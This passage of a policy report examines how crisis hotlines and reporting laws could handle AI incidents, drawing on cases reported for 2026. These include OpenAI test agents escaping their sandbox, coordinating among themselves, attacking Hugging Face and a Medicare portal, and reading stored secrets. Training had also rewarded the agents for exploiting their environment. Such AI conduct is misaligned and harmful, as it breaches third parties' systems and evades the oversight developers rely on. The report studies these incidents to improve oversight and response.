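The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, have the most precise written rules of the five arrangements. Each country must keep a national contact office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any time. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international health emergency.

COVID-19 tested this system in the winter of 2019–20. According to Chatham House, China detected the first cases in 2019 and WHO declared an international emergency in January 2020. The official death toll eventually exceeded 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 to 36.3 million.

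It is hard to judge whether China met the 24-hour limit, because the clock starts only when a government has assessed the event, and outsiders can't easily see when that happened. A government that assesses slowly can notify late and still claim to have followed the rule. An AI network would have the same loophole if developers had to report within a day of "determining" that an incident was serious. Starting the clock when an engineer first raises a credible suspicion would be stricter but would produce more false alarms.

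Earlier notification would have helped with only part of the problem. After WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency, every government knew about the outbreak, but their responses differed. Sweden relied mostly on voluntary measures, New Zealand tried to eliminate the virus and China imposed mandatory quarantines. WHO convened its emergency committee and published reports and plans, but it could not make governments follow them. Chatham House describes the global response as improvised and blames weak institutions, national self-interest and disagreement about basic facts.

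It also concludes that crises are least likely to lead to lasting cooperation when their origin is disputed, when experts have become politically controversial, or when people can blame someone in particular. An AI incident at a named company almost by definition gives people someone to blame. The developer has reason to say little, and other countries' governments have reason to treat the incident as that company's fault rather than as a weakness their own developers may share.

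### The WannaCry outbreak

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a computer's files and demands payment to unlock them. In May 2017, it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. More than a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service had files encrypted. Chatham House puts the cost to the health service at £92 million and the worldwide cost at around $8 billion.

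No one had promised to warn the victims within a set time. In Britain, private security firms led the first response together with the National Cyber Security Centre, a government body. They exchanged information largely through personal contacts. Chatham House considers this informal network agile and effective, and thinks the centre could coordinate the response despite being so new because people respected its technical knowledge.

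The network did less well at reaching the people who needed instructions. According to Chatham House, some trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. By the evening, an independent researcher outside government had stopped the spread by buying an internet domain name, which required no authority over anyone else's computers. This was partly a success for open networks of experts, but it is little evidence that a formal alert system works.

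WannaCry also suggests how fast an incident handled by an AI network might spread. If the program had started on one machine and spread at a constant rate, the number of infected machines would have doubled about every 80 minutes. At that rate, the number would grow by about 9% during ten minutes of identity checks, a delay that did very little harm in the Larkfield case, and would nearly triple during a two-hour wait for central advice. Real outbreaks don't grow so evenly, but the comparison suggests that a desk officer should check the caller's identity while sending the first defensive instructions, as long as those instructions are easy to reverse.

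The outbreak was also avoidable, since the attackers exploited a known software flaw. Britain later centralised its response to cyber crises. Much less changed internationally because, according to Chatham House, no institution had jurisdiction or a plan ready. The Institute for Security and Technology reported in 2023 that United Nations negotiators were setting up a way for any government to contact another urgently about a cyber incident.

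### The conditions under which a line works

A hotline needs contacts who answer, so the risk reduction centres kept staff at their desks all night. Exchanging telephone numbers is a poor substitute. Donald Trump once gave the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, a direct number, but Miller doubts that such an arrangement would be reliable in a crisis because it lacks a formal hotline's special protections.

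Whoever answers also needs authority to speak, or quick access to someone who has it. Kosygin and Johnson could commit their governments, so they could exchange six messages in little more than three hours on 10 June 1967. The Soviet leadership was slower four days earlier, probably in part because it decided collectively. A developer whose board has to approve every sentence would be slow for the same reason. During WannaCry, Britain's cyber centre had a different kind of authority, because others followed its advice on technical grounds.

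Agreed triggers leave less discretion to stay silent. No rule obliged Moscow or Washington to use the hotline in the weeks before the 1967 war, and neither did. In 1971, the two governments signed an agreement on accidents that specified some of the situations in which they would use the hotline, and called for notice of military activities, such as missile launches, that the other side might misread. Triggers in finance are more automatic. After the crisis of 2007–08, regulators began scoring the world's most important banks, and a bank that passes certain thresholds faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. The criterion that Gomez and colleagues propose for stolen weights would work the same way, applying whether or not an executive thinks the theft is serious.

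Protection for whoever reports has been the weakest condition in these cases. Soviet officials in 1986 could expect humiliation if they announced the accident, and a government that reports a new disease risks being blamed for what follows. The early-notification treaty and the health regulations require the country that knows first to report, but they can't shield it from the anger of others. The informal contacts during WannaCry avoided much of this problem because the hospitals and security firms involved were victims or helpers, with little reason to hide what they saw. A developer reporting its own runaway agent is in a worse position, so the confidentiality of its first alert matters more.

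Regular use and testing keep the equipment and staff ready, but they don't guarantee that the line will stay open. North and South Korea use their hotline for routine daily business, but Miller notes that periods of tension interrupt it. An AI network should therefore also test whether members answer during a dispute. For example, it could start a drill while a developer and a government are in court against each other.

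The last condition is political willingness to use the line, which is probably the most important one between governments. The Chinese defence ministry had a working telephone in February 2023, and the Russian and American presidents had a video link in 2024. Written triggers and round-the-clock staff can make it more awkward to ignore a call, but they can't force a minister to answer.

Within one country, law can partly replace willingness to communicate. A government can't compel a rival state to answer a hotline, but it can require a developer based on its territory to maintain a contact desk, report certain events and take part in drills, and it can fine the developer for refusing. The link between a government and its domestic developers may therefore be easier to make reliable than the history of hotlines suggests.

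Chatham House draws a partly different list from its case studies of the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19. It thinks the financial response worked because the major economies suffered similar harm at the same time, people understood how the trouble spread, central banks and finance ministries already existed, and these bodies could act quickly without the usual political approvals. It also records critics' objections that the response gave unelected experts too much power and that poorer countries had little say over rules that later affected them.

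What a network can achieve also depends on whether governments suffer the same harm and agree on its cause. These factors aren't among the operating conditions above because no one can arrange them in advance. A cyberattack that stops payments in every large economy would probably bring governments together more easily than an accident that embarrasses one country's leading AI company.

### CATALINK

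CATALINK, the proposed hotline for nuclear-armed states used as the example in the nuclear survey, is meant to fix some of these weaknesses. The idea came out of a 2019 workshop at Stanford, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) describes a messaging system with three components. A leader would write a text message on the Puck, a simple device used only in emergencies. The Broker would then choose the message's route. One option would be the ROCCS, a permanently active mesh network whose many points relay messages to each other over several radio frequencies and other channels, so that a message could still get through if one point failed.

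The designers want states to trust the system without trusting each other. They keep the code very simple, publish it, and plan to prove mathematically that the hardware and software work as intended. Each state would build its own devices from parts it trusts. This goes further than the 1963 agreement, under which the two governments supplied each other with teleprinters and the Soviet side bought its encoding machines from the United States.

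CATALINK would probably not be much faster than the old Moscow–Washington line. The Institute says the Puck will send messages "in minutes", and Kosygin's messages in June 1967 took between three and eight minutes to pass between terminals. CATALINK's advantages would be more members and a better chance of surviving a war. The strategist Desmond Ball warned in 1991 that the Moscow–Washington line could not keep working through a nuclear exchange.

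The number of members matters because separate lines between every pair multiply quickly. A group of *n* members needs

*n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

lines. The nine nuclear-armed states would need 36, but the European Leadership Network's *ELN Policy Fellow Sahil Shah co-authored an op-ed in Foreign Policy magazine* counts only about a dozen existing hotlines, which can't connect with each other. An AI network of ten governments and six developers would need 120. A shared system needs only one connection per member, and it lets several members join the same conversation. This would be useful in South Asia, for example, where the United States stepped in to calm crises between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2002.

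A single flaw in the same shared system might let an attacker harm every member. Openly published code should help experts find such flaws, but attackers can read it too. A multilateral AI network would also need to let members talk privately, because a developer may be willing to tell its own government about a stolen model long before it wants a competitor or a foreign ministry to know.

No head of government has yet relied on CATALINK in a crisis. Its supporters at the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, say the project is past the concept stage and that nuclear-armed states could evaluate it. The 2026 brief mentions prototype code and political and financial support from the Swiss and German governments, neither of which has nuclear weapons. The Institute has also set up a working group on crisis communications, and it held a workshop in Geneva in February 2026. The next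 step depends on the nuclear-armed states, most or all of which would have to join.

The Institute for Security and Technology lists distrust among the reasons existing hotlines fail. It also complains that governments lack clear criteria for what counts as a hotline and when to use it. CATALINK's engineering could reduce distrust of the equipment, and the Institute hopes that preparing to use the system would build some confidence between rivals. But a leader who doesn't want to speak to another leader can choose not to use the Puck. The Institute concedes that crisis lines have neither tempered nor resolved the war in Ukraine, although lines between military commands may still help limit escalation.

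### How much the cases can prove

The 1967 war ended without a clash between the superpowers, and two weeks later Johnson told Kosygin that their messages had helped. They may have, but both leaders also wanted to avoid fighting each other, which could explain both their restraint and their use of the line. Israel's advance was also nearly over by 10 June, so the most dangerous moment might have passed anyway. The hotline's effect can't be estimated without knowing what Johnson and Kosygin would have done with only their embassies, which nobody can observe.

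Comparing crises with and without good channels doesn't show whether the channels prevent escalation. Governments that maintain a good line tend to have calmer relations, more competent officials or a stronger fear of war, and any of these could prevent escalation on its own. The bias can also run in the other direction. Moscow and Washington built their hotline because they had almost fought a nuclear war, so the most dangerous pair of countries got the first line, and a simple count of crises would make hotlines look harmful.

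Successes are also easier to miss than failures. Suppose officials use a hotline 50 times, and 40 of the calls quietly settle a misunderstanding. If historians later learn of two of those successes and nine of the ten failures, they would calculate a success rate of 18% (2 out of 11) instead of the true 80%. Governments have some incentive to publicise successes, which would reduce this bias, but the people involved may not see a misunderstanding that ends after one call as a success.

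Evidence is thin even for the Moscow-Washington hotline, the most famous case. Simon and Simon (2017) knew of no earlier scholarly work on its role in any crisis. The hotline is known to have been used in 11 Cold War episodes, but researchers could readily access only the messages from 1967. Chatham House has studied more recent emergencies, but mainly to learn which ones led to new rules and institutions. A slow, disastrous response can lead to excellent rules, so this work is of little use for estimating how many hours a good channel saves.

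Designers can learn from these cases how lines can succeed and fail, though none of the cases shows how often either happens. The message about the *Liberty* shows that a direct line can bring a rival important news before any other source does. The refused call of 2023 shows that a line can work technically and still be useless. The hospitals that shut down their systems during WannaCry show that experts can share information quickly without reaching the people who need it.

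Most of the precedents link governments, so their lessons are least certain where an AI network would depend on companies. Rival governments may hide their intentions, but Johnson knew his own and could tell Kosygin about them. Larkfield's duty officer may not know what her agent has done or where its copies are. Larkfield also competes with other members of the network, and a full account of the incident could help them win its customers or help victims sue it.

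WannaCry and the financial crisis did involve private firms, but in more favourable circumstances. During WannaCry, thousands of victims and dozens of security firms could examine the malware. In the financial crisis, central banks had staff who understood banking, and they could offer the banks money. In an AI emergency, a single developer may hold most of the evidence, and the government may have few people able to check it and little to offer in return. None of these cases shows that a company in that position would call early and report honestly.

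An AI network could at least produce better evidence than the old hotlines did. The delivery times from 1967 are available because clerks recorded them and archivists later released the documents. Members of an AI network could log when someone first suspected an incident, when the alert went out, who answered and when containment began. An independent body could keep the logs confidential for a few years and then publish the times without the technical details. If the logs covered drills and minor incidents as well as emergencies, researchers could measure how often contacts answer and how long they take.

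## What exercises and the AI incidents of 2026 show

Until an AI network keeps such logs, the best substitutes are joint emergency exercises by officials and AI companies, and records of real incidents. In 2026, several developers' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. For two of these incidents, companies and governments have released enough dates to show who told whom and how long it took.

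### Exercises with the US cybersecurity agency

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American civilian networks, has run two tabletop exercises on AI. Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024) reports that more than 50 AI experts attended the first, on 13 June 2024. They responded to a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. According to CISA, they worked through how their organisations would share information and coordinate a response.

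Microsoft and Scale AI hosted the two tabletop exercises, according to CISA. In the second, Cisco and other AI companies joined critical infrastructure operators that already used AI. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* adds that international participants took part, and that the organisers wanted to learn what information people would need to share beyond the usual facts of a cyberattack.

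CISA turned the lessons into a playbook, published in January 2025. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes it as guidance for AI providers, developers and users on sharing information voluntarily with the agency and its partners. The fact sheet carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour codes for how widely recipients may share a document. An AI crisis network could use these codes for its own messages, since security staff already know them.

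The exercises show that companies and agencies were willing to practise together, and that CISA thought they needed written procedures. They show much less about how quickly anyone could reach the right official, because CISA describes the exercises' aims and procedures but not how long this took.

A tabletop exercise also leaves out some of the hardest decisions. The participants know that they are in an emergency, the people they need to talk to are in the room, and they don't risk losing customers or being sued by victims. The scenario sounds closer to an attack on a company that uses AI than to what happened in 2026, when a developer discovered that its own agents had attacked someone else.

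Governments can also review their readiness on paper. Mengesha and colleagues note that the UK government assessed all 23 of its emergency response capabilities in 2026 and, for the first time, had a red team challenge the results. Such a review, like their own pilot, can show that no agency is responsible for a task, but not whether the responsible official would answer the phone.

### Three warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

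In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents running on these models got out of the test environment and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its systems, where they looked for material that would help them pass the test. METR (August 2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

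OpenAI had at least three earlier chances to notice that something was wrong. In late May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged strange traffic. Responders traced it to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an internal software service failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

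These warnings came 46, 14 and 6 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of them, and the company accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. If staff had halted the tests on 27 June and not resumed them, the attack would probably not have happened.

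I doubt that a crisis network would have changed much at this stage. The leaders responsible for incident response had not realised that the agents were communicating with each other, so they had no emergency to report. A mandatory trigger, like the one Gomez and colleagues propose for loss of control, might have forced a call on 5 July, and an outside specialist might then have asked why the tests were about to resume. But someone at OpenAI would first have had to recognise that a failed software service met the trigger.

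OpenAI's planned changes address this gap. The company is writing triggers, graded by severity, for attempts to get around boundaries and for unauthorised coordination between agents. It is also settling which teams must respond and who decides whether to pause a test or notify an affected organisation. These are internal rules, but a network depends on them because a duty officer can pass on only the warnings she receives.

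Other causes were unrelated to communication. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment.

OpenAI was much quicker to report the flaw in the software service. It told JFrog, the company that makes the software, on 6 July, one day after discovering the compromise. Such reports are routine in computer security, with familiar procedures and an obvious recipient. OpenAI also needed JFrog's help to fix its own systems, so it had more reason to call than if it were admitting a fault to a stranger. Still, the example suggests that a developer can move fast when its staff already know whom to tell.

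### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

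On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. Willison's favourite detail, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), is that OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked for the credentials to be cancelled. OpenAI announced its role the following day.

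A network could plausibly have connected the two investigations sooner. On 16 July, Hugging Face could have sent every frontier developer a private description of the attack, including the server address if known by then. OpenAI might then have recognised its own server on 17 July, three days earlier than it did.

By then the intrusion into Hugging Face was over, so Hugging Face would have gained little except an explanation. OpenAI might have benefited more. On 19 July, its agents broke out of their test environment again and attacked OpenAI's own systems. They read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of an underlying machine. If OpenAI had stopped the tests on 17 July, it would probably have avoided this second intrusion.

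Once that intrusion had started, a telephone network would have been too slow, and an automatic cut-off would have been more useful than a call to a government. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert, and the agents did most of the serious damage during that time. Finding every copy of the models took even longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that everything using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version running.

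The case is also a mild example of misattribution. For five days Hugging Face had a criminal complaint open against an unknown attacker. Once OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own review, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face had technical evidence for this view and few reasons to think OpenAI wanted to harm it. A government that found a rival state's AI in its systems might be less willing to accept that no harm was intended.

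Other developers had to wait for details. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding a fuller account of how the attack had happened, which suggests that OpenAI had not told them much. OpenAI said it would publish a fuller account after a thorough review. It gave a shorter presentation at a security conference on 5 August and published the account on 26 August, 36 days after it first admitted its role. A careful review takes time, and publishing attack methods before they are well understood could help criminals. But other companies were running similar tests in the meantime, and a private channel would have let OpenAI send them partial findings.

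It is unclear when OpenAI first spoke to a government about the attack. OpenAI's chronology of key events lists no such contact, but it is mainly technical and could easily leave one out.

Most of these dates come from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the incident was portrayed. OpenAI commissioned a 91-page review from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). The review therefore leaves out the early alerts and the days when OpenAI worked out what had happened and told Hugging Face. An independent review of a crisis network's performance would need to cover both periods.

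### The Medicare portal in Australia

OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government system three weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. During an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent broke into a portal for Medicare statistics between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Canberra time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in Australia's parliament. Many accounts date the breach to 18 June because it was still that day in the United States.

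The portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, held aggregate statistics but no patient records. The agent retrieved some files that were not public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August while checking old tests after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff found it about 36 hours later during a daily sweep of the inbox.

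The agency's analysts began checking the report after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made it public on 24 September.

News reports often imply a delay of 84 days between the intrusion and OpenAI's email, but that figure counts from the American date to the Australian one. In Canberra time the gap was 83 days. If OpenAI found the incident on 12 August, the time until the prime minister's office knew was

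54 days to detect + 29 days to notify + 9 days inside the government = 92 days.

A perfect network could have removed the last two parts of the delay. OpenAI would have called an Australian duty desk on 12 August, and the desk would have told the prime minister's office the same day. That would have saved 38 days, but officials would still have heard about the intrusion almost eight weeks after it happened.

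Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to apologise at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He attributed the 29 days to the company wanting to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The explanation is plausible, because OpenAI was reviewing billions of test and training runs, and mistakenly reporting a breach to a foreign government would have been embarrassing and wasteful.

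But a month was too long, as Kwon acknowledged. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Events after the notification support him, since they suggest that a company waiting for all the facts may wait a very long time. On 2 October, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported a further breach, and by the hearing OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites.

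The channel was as much of a problem as the delay. Albanese called the way OpenAI notified the government "unacceptable", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In OpenAI's defence, a security researcher who finds a hole in a government website would normally write to this kind of address. But Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, so people were on duty at 2:42 a.m., and OpenAI's message did not go to them. For this part of the problem, telling developers how to reach that centre mattered more than setting up a new one.

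The email's content was better than the choice of address. OpenAI described what the agent had been able to read and do, stated that it had found no sign of access to patient records, and offered a briefing. That covers much of what a first alert should contain. However, OpenAI called the problem a "security vulnerability", and the agency's security chief passed it to colleagues as a "potential vulnerability". Those words may suggest to an official a weakness that somebody could use, not one that an AI agent has already used. A standard first line stating that an intrusion had occurred might have moved the message up the hierarchy faster.

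I don't think a network would have reduced the harm the agent itself did, because its access had ended long before OpenAI noticed. It could have reduced the chance that someone else would exploit the same flaw, which stayed open on a government server for at least another month, though the documents don't show that anyone did. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A network with an agreed rule on who speaks first, and when, would have spared both sides that political quarrel.

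OpenAI has since promised to notify affected organisations immediately and to send regular updates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) also offers to help work out how developers and governments should disclose and respond to such incidents. This is close to an offer to help design a crisis network, but it commits OpenAI to nothing specific. The Australian government went further after its own review, releasing 18 recommendations on 10 November that include mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026).

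### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's incidents are harder to judge. The company disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). One model also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

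The dates that matter most for a network are missing: when Anthropic noticed each intrusion, and when it told the three organisations. If it found the breaches in late July and told the victims that afternoon, faster notification could have saved only hours. If it knew in May, the case would look much more like the Medicare one. An early warning could have helped most with the software package, because the owners of those 15 systems needed to know to remove it.

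Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, also gave evidence at the public hearing in Sydney. He said the company had found no similar cases involving Australian government websites. This was useful information, but Australian officials learned it twelve days after the Medicare story broke. With a working network, they could have asked every frontier developer about similar cases on the first day.

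In September, Google reportedly confirmed an incident of its own from May. Without a dated account of how the company found the problem and whom it told, it is impossible to say whether a network would have made a difference.

### Detection took longer than notification

The table below separates the time each developer took to discover an incident from the time it then took to tell the organisation affected. The dates in brackets show when each step ended.

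| Case | Began | Time to detect | Time to notify | From start to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 9 days (20 July) | Same day (20 July) | 10 days (21 July) |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | 43–54 days (1–12 August) | 29–40 days (10 September) | 97 days (24 September) |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April | Date missing | Date missing | 91–120 days (30 July) |
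| Google | May | Date missing | Date missing | 93–152 days (September) |

For Hugging Face, I count detection as complete when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, not when the alert went off the day before. The Medicare figures are ranges because it is uncertain when in August OpenAI first learned of the intrusion. The Anthropic and Google totals are also ranges because only the months of the first events are known.

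In both cases with enough dates to compare, the developer took longer to detect the incident than to report it. This limits what a crisis network can achieve, since better contacts mainly speed up reporting. If OpenAI had told everyone affected as soon as it knew, Hugging Face would have heard at most a few hours earlier and Services Australia four to six weeks earlier.

A network can sometimes also help with detection, if victims use it. Hugging Face knew it was under attack at least four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were the attackers. Information from Hugging Face could have shown OpenAI where to look. This would not have worked in Australia, because Services Australia had not noticed anything. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the agency might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written to it.

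Two cases are too few to support a general rule, and these two are connected. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search its records. Developers may also detect incidents faster now that they know what to look for. If detection times fall from weeks to hours, notification will make up more of the total delay, and a network will become more valuable.

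The published cases are also a biased sample, since they include only incidents that someone detected. A developer that never reviews its old tests will have no embarrassing delays to report. It would be a mistake to punish OpenAI for the length of its list without asking how thoroughly other companies have searched.

### Victims outside the network

By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Most of these organisations would presumably never belong to a crisis network. A network of six developers and ten governments could not keep current phone numbers for every hospital, statistics office and software company that an agent might reach.

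A developer would therefore need to call a national desk, which would then need to find whoever runs the affected system. This second step caused trouble during the WannaCry outbreak, when hospitals were waiting for advice. Australia had trouble in the opposite direction, as the agency that ran the portal heard first and the national cyber officials heard nine days later. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now wants its alerts to reach several parts of a government at once. That would help, provided one of them clearly takes charge.

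Many of these hundred incidents may have been as limited as the Medicare one, so the network would need messages graded by urgency here too. It could use an urgent written notice, to be read within a few hours, for a completed intrusion with no ongoing access, and keep the emergency line free for agents that are still active.

OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of records in its search for incidents. One week at that rate costs $3.5 million, perhaps enough to run a modest night desk for a year. This suggests that most of the money will go to finding incidents rather than telling people about them. The low cost of communication is a good reason to build the network, but detection needs funding too.

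### Drills that start earlier

The 2026 incidents suggest ways governments could make exercises more realistic. CISA's participants practised sharing information about an incident they already knew about. A harder drill would begin with an ambiguous weekend alert from a developer's monitoring system. The on-call engineer would not know it was a test, but a senior person at each organisation would, so that nobody shut down a real service by mistake.

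Observers would record when the engineer asked for a second opinion, when the developer first contacted anyone outside, and when the warning reached the affected system's operators. They could also plant the victim's half of the evidence at a second company and measure how long the two companies took to connect their findings. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face took three days from their first conversation to connect theirs.

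A simpler drill would cost almost nothing. Each government could send a harmless test notice to every agency's public security address at 2:42 in the morning and time how long it took to reach the national cyber coordinator. In Australia, the real notice took nine days to reach the coordinator.

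## Laws, agreements and channels that already exist

OpenAI chose when to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach and which address to use. Laws in California, New York and the European Union limit that choice by specifying whom developers must notify of certain incidents and by when. These laws are the most definite commitments so far, but legislators wrote them to inform regulators, and a developer can comply with all of them without speaking to anyone.

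### Who must report what, and how fast

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act sets no deadline in days for these models, so the table also includes the EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

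| Rule | Who reports | To whom | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53, urgent cases | Developers of frontier models | A suitable authority, such as a police or public safety agency | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery |
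| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | New York's Department of Financial Services | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident and possible remedies | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Developers that have signed the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
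| | | | A serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights | 5 days |
| | | | A death | 10 days |
| | | | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Under the bill, a critical safety incident occurs when unauthorised access to such a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control of a model, leads to death or injury, or when a catastrophic risk results in actual harm. It also occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

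Deception is therefore the only event that developers must report before serious harm has occurred. A developer that discovers its weights have been stolen does not have to tell California until the theft has hurt someone or caused a catastrophe, whereas Gomez and colleagues would escalate the theft at once. SB 53's employee protections use a wider definition, which also covers thefts of weights that lead to property damage. Legislators could improve the reporting duty by copying that definition, and improve it further by dropping the requirement of harm.

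SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, which injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage. Whether it would have required a report of the attack on Hugging Face is less clear, because a lawyer could argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. Both cases look more like the cybersecurity breaches in the EU code. However, the AI Act concerns models on the European market, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model.

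New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but its definitions are similar. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after amendments that aligned some key terms with SB 53. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* explains that the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer that investigates slowly can therefore report long after the incident and still meet the deadline, as a government can under the disease-notification rules.

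The Larkfield case illustrates how long these deadlines are. If a reporting duty applied and the first alert went out only at the deadline, the earlier assumptions (ten systems at first, a doubling every 12 hours, and 24 hours to contain the program once the right people know) imply that the program would reach 160 systems under a 24-hour deadline, 2,560 under a 72-hour one and about 41,000 under a five-day one. Under a 15-day deadline the formula gives more than 40 billion, so the program would have run out of machines long before then. Developers are free to call sooner, but a company worried about lawsuits may treat the deadline as time to prepare its case.

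### What the reporting laws supply

A report under SB 53 must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. IRMI lists the same four items for New York. The report is short enough to fill in during an emergency. Under SB 53 a developer may also amend its report later, so it doesn't have to wait for a full explanation before filing. But the form has no place for how sure the developer is, what it has done so far, or what help it needs.

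In urgent cases, SB 53 leaves the developer to choose the right authority "based on the nature of that incident". That is sensible for a law that has to cover both cyberattacks and biological weapons, but a developer's duty officer would need to know already whether to call the police, a cyber agency or a health department. The law doesn't require anyone to give developers a list of contacts in advance, or require the agency they choose to have staff who understand AI.

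The Office of Emergency Services must review each report it receives, but SB 53 sets no deadline for a reply and gives the office no power to stop a model. The office or the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. That list does not include other developers or foreign governments, so a report about an intrusion in Australia would not necessarily reach the Australian government.

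The penalty is also modest. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI spends in two days searching its records for incidents. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report but faces no fine under that clause if it fails to do so.

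SB 53 does give the state some earlier information. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Officials are more likely to learn about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model from these summaries than from anything else the law requires. But a developer that finds such a capability in the first week of a quarter might not report it for almost three months.

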